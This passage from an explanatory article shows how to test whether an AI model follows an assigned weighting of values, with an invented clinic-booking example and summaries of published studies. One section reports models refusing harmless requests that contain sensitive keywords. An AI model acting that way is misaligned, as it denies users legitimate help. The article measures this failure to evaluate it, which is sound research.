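Effects of 0.7 and 0.3 imply the same trade-off as effects of 1.4 and 0.6, since a fairness point is worth 2.33 efficiency points in both cases. The larger pair only makes the bookings more consistent, raising Ana's chance from 73 to 88 percent. An evaluator can't tell from choices alone whether both values have become more important or the assistant has become less erratic. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) address this in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* by splitting the two effects into a ratio and an overall strength. For the clinic, the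 revealed weight on fairness is *b*F/(*b*F + *b*E) and the strength is *b*F + *b*E.

If an instruction doubled both effects from 0.5 to 1, someone who looked only at fairness would report that its importance had doubled. Dividing by the overall strength prevents this mistake, because fairness's weight is still 0.5. When the overall strength is close to zero, the ratio is meaningless because both numbers are negligible. If the assistant is perfectly consistent, the fit keeps improving as the estimated effects grow, so there is no best finite estimate unless the evaluator adds a penalty for large estimates, as Boresta and colleagues did.

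The ratio also depends on the units. In the invented example, three days of waiting are worth 0.7 and three filled minutes are worth 0.3. If we measure the effects per week and per minute instead, they become 1.63 and 0.1, and the "weight on fairness" becomes 0.94, even though the bookings are the same. The clinic has to use the points that its instruction defines. If an instruction defines no units, the evaluator should put each attribute on a common scale, usually by dividing differences by the attribute's range, and also report the exchange rate.

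Boresta and colleagues' results show how much a revealed weight depends on the range used to scale each attribute. They had models play a patient, a physician or an operations manager and choose between two ways of running an emergency department, one with shorter waits and the other with fewer weekly opening hours for a minor injuries unit. Nobody assigned the models any weights. The researchers scaled waiting over a 15-minute range and opening hours over a 63-hour range, and one model in the patient's role had a revealed weight of 0.75 on waiting. This is equivalent to treating one minute less of average waiting as worth 12.6 extra opening hours a week. If they had scaled opening hours over all 168 hours in a week, the same choices would have given a weight of 0.53.

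The formula needs a separate term for option order, for example a number that is +1 when the longer-waiting patient comes first and −1 when that patient comes second. The emergency department study shows the risk of leaving it out. For Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller of the study's two models, the fitted formula correctly predicted between 85.5 and 90.3 percent of choices on new pairs, depending on the role. This accuracy is not evidence of stable weights, because a formula containing only the order term scored exactly the same. Both formulas predicted the first option every time. In some extra pairs, one option was better on both counts, and the model still picked the worse one in 6 of 30 attempts, always when it came first.

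The larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, never made that mistake, but when each option had an advantage it chose the first one 69 to 82 percent of the time. Knowing the waits and opening hours clearly improved the predictions for its patient and operations manager roles, but made no clear difference for its physician role. The 95 percent interval for the weight ran from 0.58 to 0.80 for the larger model's operations manager, but from 0 to 1 for the smaller model's patient and physician, so the data didn't narrow those two weights at all. Both models were fairly small and ran with reasoning switched off, so a current assistant may well do better. The comparison with an order-only formula takes almost no extra work, and the clinic should make it on cases that it kept out of the fit.

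Other models have passed a test of this kind more convincingly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave four families of models choices between options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. Two drugs might differ in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, with each drug better on at least one. They showed every pair in both orders and fitted a separate formula for each model and topic to 400 problems. The formulas predicted 80.4 percent of the choices on 100 new problems. They also replaced durability with an attribute that should not matter, such as the symmetry of the packaging. According to the formula, it was the main reason for a choice less than 2 percent of the time. The clinic could run a similar check by adding the number of thank-yous in each patient's message as an attribute and confirming that its fitted effect is close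 to zero.

### Where the choice should flip

The tipping point can also distinguish two instructions that favour the same value. Suppose option A is better by 0.3 on fairness and option B by 0.6 on efficiency, with both values scored from 0 to 1 and the weights adding up to 1. The choice should then flip at a fairness weight of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.667.

At 60:40, A's advantage is 0.18 and B's is 0.24, so the assistant should choose B. At 70:30, A's is 0.21 and B's is 0.18, so it should choose A. Both instructions mention fairness first and give it the larger number, so an assistant that only reacts to which value the prompt emphasises will answer the same way both times.

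The narrow margins make the test demanding but also noisy. On the invented clinic's ten-point scale, the leads are 3 and 6 points. If the effects of the two values add up to 1, as in the earlier example, an assistant that follows its weights perfectly would choose A 35 percent of the time at 60:40 and 57 percent of the time at 70:30. The clinic would need about 180 runs to put a rate of 57 percent two standard errors above an even split. Using those runs on many different cases is better than repeating one, because repetition only gives a more precise answer about that one case.

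Pairs of cases with the same tipping point can also reveal a level shift. A case with leads of 1 and 2 points has the same tipping point as one with leads of 3 and 6, so if only the weights matter, both should flip at 0.667. A fixed tilt of 0.9 toward the longer-waiting patient would move the flip to 0.57 in the case with the larger leads and to 0.37 in the case with the smaller leads, because the same tilt is larger relative to smaller leads.

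### Raising the weight in steps

Testing two assigned weights can show that an assistant responds to them, but not how closely it follows them. A *dose-response test*, named after the practice of giving a drug in increasing doses, varies the assigned weight in steps and estimates the revealed weight at each one. The clinic might assign fairness a weight of 10, 30, 50, 70 and then 90, with the rest going to efficiency. If the assistant complies perfectly, the revealed weight matches the assigned weight at every step.

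Different failures produce recognisable patterns in the revealed weight. If the assistant ignores the instruction, the revealed weight stays flat. If it responds only to the value with the larger number, the revealed weight jumps once, near 50, and is otherwise flat. In a level shift, the constant rises but the revealed weight doesn't change. An assistant may also adjust in the right direction but too little. For example, if it acts on the square root of the assigned ratio, an instruction of 90:10 is a ratio of 9, which becomes 3, so the assistant acts as if the clinic had written 75:25. At 70:30, it acts as if the clinic had written about 60:40. The two Claude models in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues also moved in the right direction but not far enough.

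This is another reason to spread the tipping points. With a single case, even an assistant that follows the assigned weights perfectly and consistently will change its answer only once, which looks the same as a response to the larger number.

*VALUEFLOW* tests ten models on 32 values, using prompts that set four degrees from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values". It scores each response from −10 to +10 by ranking it against texts of known intensity. The score measures how strongly a response expresses a value, not how the model trades that value off against others in a decision. Models told to reject benevolence scored −3.3 on average, and those told to value it scored 6.5. For conformity, the averages were 4.7 and 7.1. Each value has its own scale, so a point of conformity isn't equal to a point of benevolence, but 4.7 is far enough above zero to show that models still expressed conformity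 when told to reject it.

The failure depended partly on wording. When the prompt named the two components of conformity, one about rules and one about relations with other people, and told the model to reject both, the score fell to −1.7. Among the other values, hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. Security mostly fell, because models expressed so much of it by default that it had little room to rise. Overall, scores changed least for Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet and most for Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.

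Refusals also became more common when the requested rejection of a value was stronger. For example, Claude declined to play a person who rejects the well-being of those close to them. A refusal doesn't show how a model trades values off, so the clinic should count refusals separately, not as low weights. It should also test steps both above and below the default, since an assistant that can raise the weight it gives fairness may be unable to lower it.

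An expression score, whether high or low, can also hide an odd decision. In one of the study's examples, the prompt describes a person who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, then offers a choice between a personal luxury and a donation to charity. Qwen3-32B donated the money and explained that this went against the interests of those people. The explanation reflected the assigned value, even though most people would call the decision generous.

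Combining values made control harder still. When two values were compatible, their effects roughly added up, and swapping the strong one with the weak one changed the responses as expected. When two values were opposed, models tended to follow one at the expense of the other. If the prompt called for strongly rejecting both, one often fell sharply while the other barely moved or even rose. With five values set to +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 largely determined the result, and the negative ones mostly weakened without reversing. When universalism was at +2, conformity could fall even if its own target was positive.

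An assistant told to weigh five values at 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 may act only on the first. An evaluator can test for this by keeping the first value at 40, swapping the 25 and the 5, and checking whether the revealed weights, those estimated from the assistant's choices, also swap for those two values.

### Testing the method on known weights

Estimates like these need checking against a model whose weights are already known. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such models by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means training them further on new examples. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between condos. Every choice involved five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.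 They worked out what each character would choose and trained the models on 50 choices per character. The training examples never included the weights.

The models then made 50 new choices for each character. The researchers divided the difference between the options on each attribute by that attribute's range, then ran a logistic regression. The estimated weights correlated with the targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. So a regression on 50 choices can recover the weights a model has, and models can apply such weights to options they haven't seen.

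Revealed weights can correlate highly with assigned weights and still be the wrong size, though. If an assistant turned 70:30 into 60:40 and 90:10 into 70:30, its weights would correlate perfectly with the assigned ones even though it followed neither instruction. For the clinic, the distance between the assigned and revealed weights is the better measure.

Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models to report their weights, in separate conversations that did not include their earlier choices. The reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so guesses about what people generally like can't explain the result. A second round of training, on correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for preferences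 that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers leave open whether the models introspect at all, since training a model to choose in a certain way might also train it to describe itself that way.

All of these weights came from training, whereas an assigned weighting comes in a prompt. A model that learns weights well from 50 examples may still apply written ones badly. The self-report test is also weaker evidence here, because the invented assistant can answer "70" by copying the number from its system prompt. Self-reports are imperfect even when there is no number to copy. When Freedman and Toni asked models to name the most important attribute in a choice they were making, the answer matched the main driver in the fitted formula 61.0 percent of the time. The fitted driver is an estimate, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the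 formula.

### When accuracy and weights part ways

The invented clinic example gives the model figures in days and minutes, but many decisions leave the model to judge how fair or how clear something is. A wrong choice can come from misjudging the facts or from weighing them wrongly. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of error for language models that judge which of two responses to a question is better. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then predicted each judge's overall choices from its own attribute judgments to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute.

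When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed 85.9 percent of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. This figure excludes two judges with a severe order bias. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy, at 64.2 percent. Judges differed much more in how they weighted the attributes, with an average correlation of 0.609 between judges. Each judge's own weights were stable, however, and estimates from separate halves of the data had a reliability of at least 0.911. The clinic can run the same check by estimating the weights from two random halves of its bookings, and it should not report a weight if the halves disagree.

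The researchers then tried to make four judges' choices match a set of reference choices more closely. Most of the reference choices were made by people. For each dataset, the researchers worked out which weights would best reproduce the reference choices and gave the judges a rubric, a written list of criteria, naming the six most influential attributes.

| Judge | Agreement with reference choices, before and after the rubric (%) | Similarity to the target weights (100 = identical direction) | Choices predicted from the original attribute judgments (%) |
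|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 → 66.8 | 58.9 → 54.2 | 77.1 → 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 → 68.1 | 60.5 → 74.3 | 80.2 → 76.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 → 73.3 | 51.2 → 71.5 | 84.6 → 82.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 → 68.1 | 69.9 → 71.9 | 79.4 → 76.2 |

One of the four judges, the smallest, made more of the right choices even as its weights moved away from the target, which shows that a rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee better weights. Dynamic Moral Profiling's closer match to human verdicts was open to other explanations for the same reason. For all four judges, the original attribute judgments also became less predictive of the final choice. The rubric may have changed how the judges perceived the responses, or led them to combine attributes in a way that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

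The rubric named its criteria without giving numbers, so this tested the effect of naming values, not of an instruction like 70:30. Cao and colleagues also tried the more direct method of keeping each model's attribute judgments and doing the weighting outside the model. This raised average agreement with the reference choices from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved. A clinic that needs an exact 70:30 weighting might do well to have the assistant score the patients and ordinary software apply the weights.

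### Whether there is one ranking to estimate

Logistic regression returns a weight for any varied set of bookings, even when the choices form a cycle, as they do for the imagined military system. Before trusting an estimate, an evaluator can check that the preferences are transitive, meaning that if Ana beats Ben and Ben beats Carla, Ana also beats Carla.

A level shift can break transitivity by itself. Suppose a hypothetical assistant values every fairness or efficiency point at 0.5 and adds a fixed bonus of 1.5 for whoever has waited longer. Ana has waited longer than Ben, and Ben longer than Carla. Each leads the next by one fairness point and trails by three efficiency points. Ana beats Ben because 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 is positive, and Ben beats Carla in the same way. Between Ana and Carla, the point differences double but the bonus doesn't, so the sum is 1.5 + 1 − 3 = −0.5 and Carla wins.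 A cycle like this suggests that the assistant is using a level shift where it should be using weights.

Wasson and colleagues tested whether each of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking. They counted a fit as loose if the model favoured the higher-ranked option at least half the time in every pair, and decisive if it did so at least 90 percent of the time. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted loosely and 8 decisively. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 loose fits out of 12, of which 6 were decisive. DeepSeek had 9 loose fits and no decisive ones, so it usually had a ranking but followed it weakly.

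Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model draws on several rankings, each sensible in itself, instead of one. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings.

Averaging each model's answers over all 12 sets, as many evaluations do, removed most of the disorder. Four of the five models now had a single ranking, and these rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's rankings in individual sets.

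Averaging an assistant's choices over two listing orders can produce a consistent ranking even when its choices in each order form a cycle. In another invented example, with the patients listed one way, the assistant picks Ana over Ben 90 percent of the time, Ben over Carla 90 percent and Carla over Ana 60 percent, which is a cycle. With the list reversed, it picks Ben over Ana 60 percent of the time, Carla over Ben 60 percent and Ana over Carla 90 percent, which is a cycle in the opposite direction. Averaged over both orders, it picks Ana over Ben, Ben over Carla and Ana over Carla, each 65 percent of the time, which ranks Ana first, Ben second and Carla third.

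These findings don't transfer directly to the clinic, since the models had no assigned ranking and answered without reasoning first. The vignettes also differed somewhat in severity, which may explain some of the variation in rankings between sets, but not the changes when the same pairs appeared in reverse. A model with explicit scores and weights and time to calculate has a much easier task. Still, the clinic should estimate the weights separately for each listing order and each type of case before pooling. If the separate estimates disagree, or the bookings keep forming cycles, the clinic should report that no single weight describes the bookings.

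## Changing the facts of the case

A regression pools hundreds of bookings that differ in many ways at once, and the accuracy of its weights depends on the formula used. An evaluator can check the weights more directly by changing one fact in a single case and comparing the bookings before and after. This controlled edit is called a *counterfactual perturbation*.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapts two tests of this kind from software engineering. In a *directional test*, the edit should move the answer in a predicted direction. In an *invariance test*, the edit, such as a rewording, should leave the answer unchanged. Both tests compare two answers, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer to either case. This helps when instructions are vague. "Prioritise fairness" implies that a shorter wait should never help Ana get the slot at the invented clinic, even though the instruction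 doesn't determine whether she or Ben should get it.

### One edit, step by step

The evaluator first picks a fact that the assigned value makes relevant, such as Ana's wait, since the clinic defines fairness by days waited. The evaluator cuts her wait from 24 days to 18, still longer than Ben's 12, and changes nothing else. As before, this lowers her total at 70:30 to 5.1, below Ben's 5.5, so the slot should go to Ben.

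The prediction should also include the rough size of the change. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that each point on either value adds 0.5 to the log-odds under the control prompt, and that the instruction should change these effects to 0.7 for fairness and 0.3 for efficiency. Six days equal two fairness points, so the log-odds of booking Ana should fall by 1.0 under the control prompt and by 1.4 under the instruction.

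| Invented assistant | Books Ana at 24 days | Books Ana at 18 days | Drop in percentage points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control prompt | 27% | 12% | 15 | 1.0 |
| Instruction adds a level shift of 2 | 73% | 50% | 23 | 1.0 |
| Instruction changes the weights | 73% | 40% | 33 | 1.4 |

The evaluator should use log-odds to compare the edit's effect with and without the instruction. In percentage points, the edit seems to matter more with the instruction than under the control prompt, but only because the instruction shifts the probabilities closer to 50 percent.

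The clinic would need about 600 runs of each of the four prompts (two waits, each with and without the instruction) to put the difference between 1.0 and 1.4 two standard errors above zero. The runs would have to be spread over many cases with edits of the same size.

It also helps to edit the lighter value. If Ben's visit shrinks from 27 minutes to 21, he loses two efficiency points, and the log-odds of booking Ana should rise by 1.0 under the control prompt but only 0.6 under the instruction. An assistant that has only become more consistent would respond more strongly to both edits.

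Some assistants give the same answer on every run, so the evaluator has no probabilities to compare. The evaluator can instead shorten Ana's wait one day at a time until the assistant gives the slot to Ben. At a 70:30 weighting, the 18 extra minutes that Ben fills count as much as 7.7 days of waiting, so Ana should keep the slot at 20 days and lose it at 19. An assistant that weighs the two values equally would give her the slot only if she had waited more than 30 days.

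### Checking that nothing else changed

The original case and the edited one form a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ in one small respect. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommends that experts make small edits to existing test items that change the right answer. It contrasts these with adversarial examples, where the edit changes the model's answer but not the right one. Success on expert edits gives only an upper bound on how well a model handles such edits in general, since it may handle every edit the experts thought of and fail on others.

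Keeping the difference between two versions of a case small takes care. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses pairs of phrases, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. The two versions have the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and differ in one to three of them. Moral pairs share their sentence templates with pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Five annotators, who didn't know a pair's category or what the study expected, judged which version was better and by what standard. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard, with further limits on how moral they rated the difference. They set this rule before collecting any ratings. Of the 242 pairs, 227 passed and about one in sixteen failed,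 despite the care taken in writing them.

The invented clinic can do something similar on a smaller scale. A file comparison will confirm that the only change is from "24" to "18", but someone still has to read the whole case for lines that contradict the new number, such as a request date or a remark that Ana has waited "nearly a month". Several staff members who don't know the test's purpose can then judge which patient has the stronger claim under the clinic's definition, and whether the two versions differ in any other way that matters.

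Liga and colleagues also showed each pair with and without the word "morally". Many of the internal features that had seemed to detect moral content responded mostly to that word. An evaluator can use the same method to separate the effects of wording and content on a model's decisions.

### Crossing the word with the facts

A model that only matches keywords can pass a directional test if the wording changes along with the facts. Patients who have waited a long time are probably more likely to write that it's only fair for them to go next, so in ordinary requests the word "fair" and the longer wait tend to favour the same person. A two-by-two design varies the word and the length of the wait independently.

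In the invented clinic's version, Ana has waited either 24 days or 6, and either she or Ben uses the word "fair". Ben's 12-day wait, the length of each visit (9 minutes for Ana, 27 for Ben) and the 70:30 instruction stay the same.

| Invented case | Ana | Ben | Books if it weighs the facts | Books if it matches keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Word and facts favour Ana | 24 days. "It's only fair that I go next." | 12 days. "I'd be very glad to go next." | Ana (6.5 to 5.5) | Ana |
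| 2. Decoy: Ben calls his booking fair | 24 days. "I'd be very glad to go next." | 12 days. "It's only fair that I go next." | Ana (6.5 to 5.5) | Ben |
| 3. Decoy: Ana calls her booking fair | 6 days. "It's only fair that I go next." | 12 days. "I'd be very glad to go next." | Ben (5.5 to 2.3) | Ana |
| 4. Word and facts favour Ben | 6 days. "I'd be very glad to go next." | 12 days. "It's only fair that I go next." | Ben (5.5 to 2.3) | Ben |

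In each decoy, the patient who appeals to fairness has waited half as long as the other, so booking that patient is the less fair choice under the clinic's definition. An evaluator who tried only cases 1 and 4 would give the keyword matcher a perfect score. An assistant that only tries to fill slots would book Ben all four times and fail cases 1 and 2.

Most real assistants will fall in between. Suppose one books Ana 95, 60, 40 and 5 percent of the time in the four cases. Averaged over the two wordings, the longer wait raises her chance from 22.5 to 77.5 percent, an effect of 55 points. Averaged over the two waits, the word "fair" raises it from 32.5 to 67.5 percent, an effect of 35 points. This assistant uses the facts, but a patient can still greatly improve their chance of being booked by writing "fair".

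The clinic should run the same four cases under the control prompt. If the word "fair" has no effect there, the instruction introduced the keyword matching. If it has the same effect, the assistant already responded to such appeals without the instruction. The clinic can also check by swapping the weights to 30:70. Ben should then be booked in all four cases, so if the assistant still books Ana whenever she writes "fair", it is responding to the word rather than the weights.

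These four cases can't detect a level shift, since an assistant with a large fixed bias toward the longer-waiting patient would book correctly in all of them. Changing 6 days to 18 fixes this, because Ana has still waited longer but Ben should get the slot.

The word could also go in the options, as in "Fair option: book Ben". This is a stronger decoy, but the result is harder to interpret, because whoever wrote the label might know something that the case leaves out, and a sensible assistant could give the label some credit. A patient's own plea carries less information than such a label.

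*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the closest published design to this one, but it separates values from style. It showed nine models a fictional user's past choices, in which each value was always paired with the same stylistic feature. For example, the user might always prefer a harm-avoiding, formal assistant to a just, informal one. The next choice swapped the styles, so the user had to choose between a harm-avoiding, informal assistant and a just, formal one. The models predicted that the user would follow the value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had guessed. Explicitly telling the models to go by the value raised this to 33 percent, and asking them to reason first lowered it to 25 percent.

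The options expressed the intended values. When people knew which value a user preferred, they predicted the matching option in 91 percent of trials, and when they knew both combinations of value and style, they told the options apart with 98 percent accuracy. But the 30 percent figure doesn't apply to the clinic. Nobody told the models which value the user held, and in the examples the style predicted the choices as well as the value did, so following the style was hardly an error. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are also old.

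### When a word outweighs its context

Stronger evidence comes from safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) masked the words of 150 harmful requests one at a time to find which words most affected whether a model refused. GPT-4o then wrote a harmless request around the same sensitive words, for instance about defending a computer system. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with standard safety training refused 98.67 percent of the harmful requests and 94.67 percent of the harmless ones. Mislabelled requests are unlikely to explain the second figure, since a human expert judged 98.67 percent of requests written this way to be harmless.

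This test leaves out harmless requests without the sensitive words and harmful requests phrased innocently. Without the latter, we can't tell how well the model recognises harm itself. A model that refused everything would have produced nearly the same figures, though this one still solved 91.8 percent of a set of mathematics problems. A version trained partly on harmless requests like those in the test refused 98.00 percent of the harmful set and 32.67 percent of the harmless one. Training can therefore reduce refusals of harmless requests, although the test closely resembled the training data.

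In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) gave six models 75 requests for films or television series, each with a line stating that the user was a teenager. A judge model decided whether the replies were suitable for a teenager. They then replaced an ordinary adjective with a suggestive one, so that "a good movie" became "an explicit movie", and left the line about the user unchanged.

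| Model | Unsuitable replies, original wording | Unsuitable replies with "explicit" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-12B | 85.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0% | 45.3% (not a significant change) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3% | 90.7% |

Most of the models gave the teenager safer replies, often refusals, when the request contained a warning word, although the user's age was the same in both versions. The two versions are a flawed minimal pair, though, because asking for an explicit film is a different request from asking for a good one. Misra and colleagues concede that the swap may have changed the request's meaning, and Gemini's results would make sense if it simply supplied what the user had asked for. The results for the original wording are more informative. Five of the six models gave unsuitable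 replies more than half the time, so stating the user's age was often not enough to produce a suitable reply.

Both studies concern refusals and content restrictions, and neither assigned a weighting. They show that trained models can rely on keyword matching, but they don't measure how often this happens when a model is told to weigh one value against another.

### How far relevant facts move moral judgments

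Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran large-scale directional tests, also without assigned values. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. GPT-4o wrote up to three edited versions of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed the edits. One kind of edit spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule ("to prevent greater loss of life"), another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family or others close to the decision-maker.

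They tested 22 models with reasoning switched off, and found only marginal differences when they checked with it on. Each model answered each scenario 60 times, ten for each combination of three question formats and two option orders. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule after each kind of edit, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

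In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, people's answers shifted about as much as the models' did. People responded most to closeness (12.2 points), then to vivid suffering (10.5) and least to stated benefits (8.3), whereas the models on average responded most to stated benefits. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the edits as they did.

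All three edits should push answers toward breaking the rule, and the study included no morally irrelevant edits as controls, an omission listed among its limitations. A model that became more likely to favour breaking the rule whenever any phrase was added to a dilemma would therefore look sensitive to context. The clinic can guard against this by including edits that favour each side and adding an irrelevant detail of the same length to some cases.

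Sauter and Schirmer also told Llama-3.1-8B to emphasise or suppress one kind of consideration, which brings their study closer to testing an assigned weighting. They compared the results with those of changing the model's internal activity. Changing the activity amplified all three shifts more than the instruction did. For suppression, the instruction had the stronger effect only for stated benefits, where it pushed the shift below zero. An instruction to ignore benefits should only reduce their effect to zero. To tell whether the model had begun to count benefits against an action or had become stricter in general, an evaluator would also have to give the same instruction with the unedited dilemma.

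### When an edit changes more than the text

Changing one number in a minimal pair can also change several things the assistant infers from it. If Ana has waited 24 days, the assistant may assume that her complaint isn't urgent or that she turned down an earlier slot. Cutting the wait to 6 days could change those assumptions, and the assistant might base the booking on them instead of on the wait.

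Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, documented this problem in people. They told 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons and varied whether it was a democracy. They then asked about ten background features that the country's current form of government could not have affected, most of them as they had been ten years earlier. With the basic description, people who read about a democracy answered differently on all ten from people who read about a non-democracy. For example, they were more likely to think the country was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States.

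Language models make similar inferences. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 products. As a product's price rose, the model filled in a higher past price, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date. Real shoppers bought less as prices rose, but the simulated ones bought most at mid-range prices. Imitating customers is different from choosing between patients, but a scheduling assistant also has to fill in what its cases leave out.

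The clinic can use placebo questions to detect the problem. It gives the assistant each version of the case in a separate query and asks how urgent Ana's complaint is and whether she has cancelled before. If the answers differ between versions, the edit has changed more than the wait.

Preventing it is harder. Dafoe and colleagues found that asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Stating the background facts helped, but mainly for those facts and closely related ones. With language models, stating facts also creates a problem, because a detail mentioned in the prompt can dominate the decision. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of the product competing with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost the same or less, and never when it cost more. If the clinic adds that both complaints are routine, it should add the same sentence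 to every version, including those under the control prompt.

Dafoe and colleagues found that the most effective remedy was to let chance decide the fact within the story. In their scenario, an assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy, which stayed democratic if the president survived and became a dictatorship otherwise. This sharply reduced most of the differences in background beliefs. The invented clinic could explain that it drew registration dates by lot and that Ana's was early or late. It should state the odds, since a similar story about a childcare lottery worked less well, possibly because the losers assumed there were few places. The story must also not give Ana a new claim to fairness. If a computer fault at the clinic had delayed her request, for example, many people would think the clinic owed her the slot.

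Gui and Toubia instead described the experiment in the prompt, including that the price was random. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by 1 to more than 60 percent. The clinic could likewise state that waiting times in these cases are random and unrelated to anything else about the patients. However, an assistant told that it is in an experiment may behave differently than it does in normal use.

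The comparison with the control prompt also offers some protection. If the assistant infers from a long wait that Ana's complaint is minor, it will probably do so with or without the instruction, so the effect largely cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. The effect doesn't cancel if the instruction changes how much weight the assistant gives the inferred fact. For example, an assistant that suspects the clinic of neglecting Ana may give that suspicion more weight when instructed to be fair.

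Two edits can expose such a case. One cuts Ana's wait from 24 days to 18, and the other raises Ben's from 12 days to 18. Both reduce the difference between their waits to six days, which under the clinic's definition takes away two fairness points and leaves Ben ahead by 0.4. But each edit might also change what the assistant infers about the person whose wait was edited. If the two edits move the bookings by clearly different amounts, the assistant is responding to something other than the difference in waiting time.

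## Rewording the instruction, the case and the question

The invented clinic's assistant should give the slot to Ben if Ana's wait drops from 24 days to 18, but not if someone rewrites 24 days as "three weeks and three days". The second change is an invariance test, which an evaluator can run on the instruction, the case, or the question and its answer format.

| Place | Original wording (invented clinic) | Reworded version | What a changed booking would mean |
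|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Weigh fairness at 70 and efficiency at 30." | "Fairness counts for 70 percent of the decision and efficiency for 30 percent." | The weights in use depend on how the clinic phrases them |
| Case | "Ana has waited 24 days." | "Ana asked for an appointment 24 days ago." | The booking depends on how someone tells the facts |
| Question and answer format | "Who gets the slot, Ana or Ben?" | "Which patient do you book? Answer A for Ben or B for Ana." | The booking depends on the form of the answer |

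The clinic writes the instruction and the question, so it can choose one wording of each and test that. It can't do the same for the cases, because patients and receptionists write those in their own words. Sensitivity to how cases are worded is therefore the greater practical risk, but rewording the instruction is a better test of whether the assistant applies the weights at all.

### Flip rates and repeat runs

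The usual score is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the answer differs between the original and reworded prompts. The flip rate alone exaggerates the effect of wording, because many models give different answers even to the same prompt.

Suppose the invented assistant books Ana in 90 percent of runs. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. If a rewording lowers her chance to 80 percent, a run of the original and a run of the reworded prompt will disagree 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 percent of the time. Most of that 26 percent flip rate is noise. Subtracting only the original prompt's 18 percent would overstate the rewording's effect, because the reworded prompt is noisier, and two runs of it disagree 32 percent of the time. Subtracting the average of the two baselines, 25 percent, leaves 1 percentage point for the rewording. This remainder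 always equals the square of the difference between the two booking rates, here 0.1².

Noise can also hide an effect. If the assistant books Ana 50 percent of the time under the original wording and 90 percent under the new one, the flip rate between them is 50 percent, the same as the evaluator would get by repeating the original. The rewording therefore seems harmless, although it raised her chance of being booked by 40 points. Repeating the new wording gives a flip rate of only 18 percent, so the average baseline for the two versions is 34 percent, and the flip rate between them exceeds it by 16 points. The evaluator should therefore repeat both versions and report the booking rates as well as the flips.

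*JudgeSense* (2026) reports this masking in language models used as judges of other models' answers. For judges that were less consistent on identical prompts, the measured effect of paraphrasing was closer to zero. One judge gave conflicting judgments on more than a fifth of identical prompts.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, doesn't remove the need for a baseline. When Libert and colleagues repeated batches of 300 identical runs, the results varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, even at a temperature of zero. Other models hardly vary. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models ten times each. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the cases, including many that divided a panel of 25 physicians.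 When a model is this consistent, nearly every change in its recommendation after a rewording is caused by the rewording.

### Rewording the instruction

A valid rewording of a 70:30 weighting has to keep the numbers. "Put fairness well ahead of efficiency" is a different instruction, so an assistant that responds to the difference is behaving correctly.

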